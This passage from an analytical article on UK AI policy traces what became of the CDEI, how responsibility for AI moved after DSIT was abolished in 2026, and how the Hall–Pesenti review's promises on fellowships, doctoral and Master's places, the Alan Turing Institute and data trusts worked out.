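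Critics connected the closures with Sunak's interest in the most advanced AI systems. In 2023 he had set up the Foundation Model Taskforce, later the Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million for work on AI safety. In Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* (2023), a former board member said that future "existential" risks were easier to discuss than current uses of AI, which raised awkward questions about public policy. Ministers described the taskforce as complementary to the new group of advisers. When an MP asked whether the taskforce included anyone from the AI Council, Scully (2023), in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, replied for the government that former members had been invited to join the wider group, but did not say whether any belonged to the taskforce.

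The two accounts are compatible, since a minister who has lost interest in a committee can let its members' terms run out. The claim about lost interest comes mainly from anonymous sources, and the board members who wrote publicly in September 2023 were warm about the CDEI. Even so, the long delay over legislation and the weak support for the transparency standard suggest that the critics were largely right about the CDEI. There is less evidence that the government neglected the Council, whose main request it had met.

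A more practical objection is that the pool of experts was less accountable to the public than the CDEI's board. The board kept minutes, and its members came through the formal process for public appointments. The pool may well have been more varied and flexible, as ministers intended, but officials could consult it as they chose, and outsiders might find it difficult to learn whom they asked or what advice they ignored.

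The CDEI's staff continued without the board. On 6 February 2024 the government renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, saying that this described its mission more accurately (UK government, *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, 2024). The new name replaced "ethics" with "adoption", a word used in the 2017 Budget announcement. Murray (2025), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, told Parliament that the new name had not changed the remit, though the centre's functions had evolved since 2018.

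The unit lasted less than a year under that name. In January 2025 the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced that DSIT was dividing the unit's work among three teams. The Government Digital Service took the work on algorithmic transparency and the public sector's use of AI, and the new AI Opportunities Unit took AI assurance. The researchers who studied public attitudes joined a team working on digital inclusion. Sixteen months after closing the CDEI's board, the department was also planning to have a named group of advisers again, the Responsible AI Advisory Panel.

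### Who holds AI policy now

Responsibility for AI policy now lies mainly with the Prime Minister's office and the business department. In July 2026, Andy Burnham's new government announced the abolition of DSIT. Its *Machinery of Government changes* moved AI strategy to the centre of government, where a new AI Taskforce would direct it. Ministers gave a fuller division of responsibilities in September, as Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*.

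| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Overall AI strategy | AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and the civil service's use of AI | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| AI growth, investment and infrastructure | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
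| AI Economics Institute | The Prime Minister's office and the Treasury |
| Digital government, digital skills and cyber security | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |

The culture department also took over the Government Digital Service, so the CDEI's former work on algorithmic transparency has probably returned to the department that sponsored the centre in 2018. The table is incomplete because ministers admitted in September that they had yet to allocate a "small number of policy areas". MPs on the science and technology committee had asked for details in August, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026).

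Dunlop called the change a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank. She argued that DSIT had been able to consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's own digital services. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now works across two departments, neither of which runs the Government Digital Service. Dunlop also doubted that a move to the centre would speed up the public sector's use of AI, because the Government Digital Service had struggled to bring about change when it was in the Cabinet Office.

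There is also a case for the new arrangement, because AI affects most departments and the Prime Minister's office is better placed than a single ministry to settle disagreements between them. Narayan also attends Cabinet, which brings the government closer to the Cabinet-level champion that Hall and Pesenti wanted in 2017. But he shares responsibility for AI with a taskforce and several other ministers, so the coordination problem that the Lords identified in 2020 remains.

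## What became of the promises on researchers, students and data

The main accounts of the deal's results are the government's own progress reports of 2019 and 2021. In the 2021 report, the government introduced its entries on fellowships, doctorates and Master's courses with the words "we announced", and gave the number of places, not the number of people who filled them. It did report how many companies joined Tech Nation's growth programme for AI firms: 29 in the first year and 32 in the second. The reports are fairly good evidence of what ministers set up, but weaker evidence of how many people benefited.

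### Turing AI Fellowships

Hall and Pesenti wanted fellowships to bring AI researchers to British universities and keep them there, with posts shared with companies and pay that could compete with industry. In the deal, the government promised a first cohort of ten. The Alan Turing Institute appointed only five in 2019, but UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public funding body that includes EPSRC, appointed 15 more in November 2020, passing the target.

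The UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* puts the original budget at £46 million and names 30 fellows in a list updated in February 2025. Rishi Sunak, as Chancellor, had added £20 million to raise the number of senior awards from five to ten. In November 2026 UKRI announced another 20 fellows, supported by more than £39 million of government money.

| Scheme | Announced or awarded | Fellows | Intended for |
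|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 2019 | 5 | Mainly mid-career AI researchers |
| Acceleration | 2020 | 15 | Mid-career AI researchers with high potential |
| World-Leading Researcher | 2021, 2023 and 2024 | 10 | Leading AI researchers, whether moving to the UK or already there |
| Pioneer | 2026 | 17 | Experts in other disciplines who want to use AI |
| Global | 2026 | 3 | Leading AI researchers living abroad |

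Research Professional News' *Fellowships aim to have “transformative effect on international AI research and innovation landscape”* reports that the first five World-Leading Researcher fellows shared £18 million from the government and £15.7 million from industry collaborators. Research Live's *UKRI announces Turing AI Fellows* reports £15 million from UKRI for the three appointed in 2024. That is an average of £5 million each, compared with £3.6 million of public money for each of the first five. The awards pay for a research team as well as a professor, so the amounts do not reveal whether the fellow's own salary came close to what a technology company would offer. Ghahramani, for one, clearly held a shared post, with a senior research job at Google alongside his Cambridge chair.

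It is harder to tell how many fellows the programme brought to the country, because the government's list gives each fellow's university but not where they worked before. Several of the senior fellows were already well established in Britain, including Michael Wooldridge and Philip Torr at Oxford and Mirella Lapata at Edinburgh, but Samuel Kaski came to Manchester from Finland. Lawrence left Amazon for Cambridge in 2019, the year of the first round, but he took a chair endowed by DeepMind and might have moved without the fellowship.

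The first 30 awards therefore seem aimed more at retaining researchers than at recruiting them. Retention was one of the stated aims, and it was worthwhile if companies would otherwise have hired these people. But some of the fellows would probably have stayed anyway. UKRI could test this by comparing the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed an award.

The government also said in the deal that universities in all four UK nations would host fellows. The 2025 list has 26 in England, four in Scotland and none in Wales or Northern Ireland, although Damien Coyle won his award at Ulster University before moving to Bath. Half of the 30 were at the Alan Turing Institute's five founding universities, including six at Oxford. Oxford gained two more in the latest round, as the University of Oxford announced in *New Turing AI Fellows will help strengthen the UK's AI capability* (2026).

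The Global Fellowships are meant to recruit researchers from abroad. UKRI's *Turing AI Global Fellowships* requires applicants to have lived outside the UK for at least 24 months and to move to the UK before they start. There is no nationality requirement, so a British researcher returning from California would qualify. EPSRC will pay up to £4.5 million for a fellowship of up to five years. Fellows may hold a post in industry if they spend at least half of full-time hours on the fellowship. UKRI sought up to five fellows and appointed three. It accepted applications only through organisations with at least £25 million of active AI research funding, which should give fellows strong colleagues but excludes smaller universities.

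Most of the 2026 awards have a different purpose from the one Hall and Pesenti intended. The 17 Pioneer fellows are specialists in other subjects. One new fellow, the economic historian Neil Cummins, will use AI to study more than a million handwritten wills. This may well be a good use of public money now that AI is useful in so many disciplines, but it does little to stop AI researchers from leaving universities. In January 2025 the government's adviser Matt Clifford recommended 15 Pioneer awards and a further 25 Acceleration and World-Leading Researcher awards, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Rhodes Scholarships for AI’ backed under UK action plan*. UKRI has exceeded the Pioneer figure, but its 2026 announcement contains only three awards for leading AI researchers, all of them Global Fellowships.

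### Doctoral students

The UK government set targets of 200 extra studentships a year and 1,000 supported places at any one time by 2025. It also promised 450 new PhD places in the deal, but did not explain how the three figures fitted together. In February 2019 it announced 16 Centres for Doctoral Training, which would deliver "1,000 new PhDs" over five years. It expected the first 200 students to start that year.

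The two totals of 1,000 measure different things. The 2018 target counts everyone enrolled on a given day, while the 2019 figure adds up five annual intakes of about 200. Courses at these centres usually last four years, so the 16 centres would have at most about 800 students at once. To reach 1,000 at one time, the government also had to count AI students with other public funding. That should not have been difficult, because EPSRC was already supporting several hundred before the review.

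The centres could not have produced 1,000 doctorates in five years, because a student who joined the last of the five intakes, in 2023, would finish in about 2027. Ministers must have meant 1,000 students starting a PhD, some of whom will leave without one.

The government probably met its 2025 target, judging by the places it funded. In 2023, UKRI announced £117 million for 12 further AI training centres, and their first students started before the last students at the earlier centres had finished. The 2021 report repeats the figure of 1,000 but doesn't state how many students had arrived in the first two intakes.

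techUK's *UK government launches AI for Science Strategy* describes a later plan with the same number, which aims to train at least 1,000 "AI-fluent" researchers over five years, partly by expanding doctoral programmes. These could presumably include chemists who use AI well. As with the Pioneer fellowships, ministers now want more scientists who can use AI, as well as more specialists who develop it.

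### Master's and conversion courses

The evidence is thinnest for the industry-funded Master's courses, for which the deal set a target of 200 students a year. In 2021 the government named 18 organisations that had funded "additional AI Masters places and/or work-based placements" since April 2019. This wording counts a firm that offered one student a placement the same as a firm that paid for ten degrees. The list of "companies" also includes the Data Lab, a publicly funded innovation centre in Scotland.

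There had been two autumn intakes by then, so the target implied about 400 students, or an average of 22 for each of the 18 organisations to fund. DeepMind or BAE Systems could have afforded that, but it seems a lot for the small firms on the list. Companies did contribute to the programme, but it was probably smaller than ministers had promised.

The UK government went further than the review on conversion courses for graduates in other subjects. The review had only asked universities to explore demand, but in 2019 the government announced 2,500 places in AI and data science, starting in 2020, with up to 1,000 government-funded scholarships. By 2021 it was describing "up to" 2,500 places, which made the original target a maximum.

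The Office for Students, which regulates higher education in England, ran the programme. The scholarships were worth £10,000 each and were meant for groups under-represented in the field, such as women, Black students and disabled students. In 2022 ministers, who evidently thought the courses were working, promised £23 million for up to 2,000 more. The scholarships gave a real opportunity to students who could not otherwise have paid for a second degree. To judge the effect on the skills shortage, one would also need to know how many graduates went into AI jobs they could not otherwise have got.

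Ministers later returned to the idea of an elite Master's programme. Clifford had proposed a scholarship modelled on the Rhodes, which brings students from abroad to Oxford, and DSIT aimed to establish one by autumn 2026. The government then announced AI Master's places with fully funded tuition and access to industry, whereas in 2018 it had expected companies to sponsor Master's students.

### The Alan Turing Institute

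The Alan Turing Institute's expansion was among the first of the review's recommendations to take effect. By the time ministers backed the expansion in the deal, the institute had added AI to its remit and announced eight university partners beyond the original five. In 2023 it opened a wider network to other universities.

The Alan Turing Institute's role in the fellowships shrank over the same period. The government had said in the deal that Turing fellows would also be based at the institute. UKRI's terms for the Global Fellowships allow fellows to use the institute's offices but do not require them to work there. UKRI also made the institute's future support for fellows "subject to renewal", a sign that the institute's own future was uncertain.

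An independent review for EPSRC criticised the institute's governance in 2024, but the government still promised the institute £100 million over five years. In December 2024, more than 90 staff wrote to the board saying they lacked confidence in the institute's leaders, who were reorganising its research and planning redundancies.

The dispute then shifted to the institute's purpose. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, wrote to its chair asking for the institute to put defence and national security first and to change its leadership. He indicated that its longer-term funding could depend on this. Staff complained to the Charity Commission that the threat to funding could cause the institute to collapse. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned that September.

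Hall objected that an institute concentrating on defence would no longer be a national institute for AI, and argued that ministers who wanted a defence institute should set one up under that name. Other researchers feared for the institute's work on health and the environment. The government also had a serious argument. In 2017 bringing scattered researchers together could justify a national institute, but many universities now have large AI groups of their own, and the institute needs to do something that they cannot. Defence is a plausible candidate because it involves secret data and a single public customer. That is a reason to have a defence programme, which the institute already had, but not to put defence before everything else.

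In April 2026, UKRI praised the Alan Turing Institute's science but found its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory", with a plan for improvement due in September. By the end of November, a midterm review had found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026), which reports that the institute is on the right trajectory after a turbulent period. This is better than the April finding, though progress towards good value is a lower standard than providing it. The institute became a national body, as the Hall–Pesenti Review had recommended, but it has had more difficulty persuading the government that it is worth the money.

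### Data trusts

Hall and Pesenti used "data trust" to mean a repeatable framework of terms and procedures, "not a legal entity". For example, a hospital and a software company could adapt a standard agreement about who may use patient records and for what, instead of paying lawyers to draft a new one. The review also proposed a support organisation to maintain the templates and advise the parties.

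The government funded a different kind of data trust, working with Innovate UK, its innovation agency, and the Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit that promotes better use of data. The ODI defined a data trust as a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data, meaning that someone other than the parties decides who may use the data and on what conditions. An independent steward can settle disputes and may reassure the public. But it needs staff, an income and a legal form, so it costs much more than a template that leaves the parties to check each other's compliance.

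The ODI ran three pilots, whose results it published in April 2019:

- **Illegal wildlife trade.** Conservation groups hold photographs and sound recordings that could train software to detect poachers or help border officers recognise banned animal products.
- **Food waste.** Manufacturers and retailers could measure waste better by pooling sales data, but this data is commercially sensitive.
- **Public services in Greenwich.** The London borough considered how to share data from sensors, such as those that monitor parking spaces and energy use.

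None of the pilots created a working trust. They covered only the first two stages of a trust's life, scoping and design. The government reported "huge demand" from organisations that wanted to explore data trusts, and several potential benefits, such as balancing conflicting views about access and reducing the cost of managing data. But organisations can explore an idea without committing to much, and the pilots stopped before the harder test of whether competing supermarkets would hand over their sales figures and pay a steward to look after them.

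Lawyers advising the ODI also concluded that trust law was a poor fit for data trusts, partly because a trust normally holds property and English law does not readily treat data as property. They preferred to use contracts or companies instead. This brought the ODI's data trust closer to the review's original idea, although the ODI's version kept the independent steward.

In 2019 ministers said they looked forward to others continuing the work. Two years later, their list of achievements included the same three pilots, but no operating trust or support organisation. Researchers continued with a third version of the idea, proposed by Lawrence and the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix, in which individuals pool their rights over personal data and appoint trustees to negotiate for them. The Data Trusts Initiative, which they helped to lead from Cambridge, began supporting pilots in 2022 with charitable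 money. Hall and Pesenti had wanted to get more data to AI developers, whereas these trusts are meant to give people more control over how developers and others use it.

Progress on the review's second recommendation, about publishing the data behind publicly funded research, has been slower but more concrete. Under the government's 2025 AI for Science Strategy, UKRI will require relevant experimental data from the facilities it owns to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable by 2030, techUK reports. This requirement is narrower than the one Hall and Pesenti proposed, because most publicly funded research takes place elsewhere. Not all of the data has to be open either, since a facility can still restrict access if it states the conditions.
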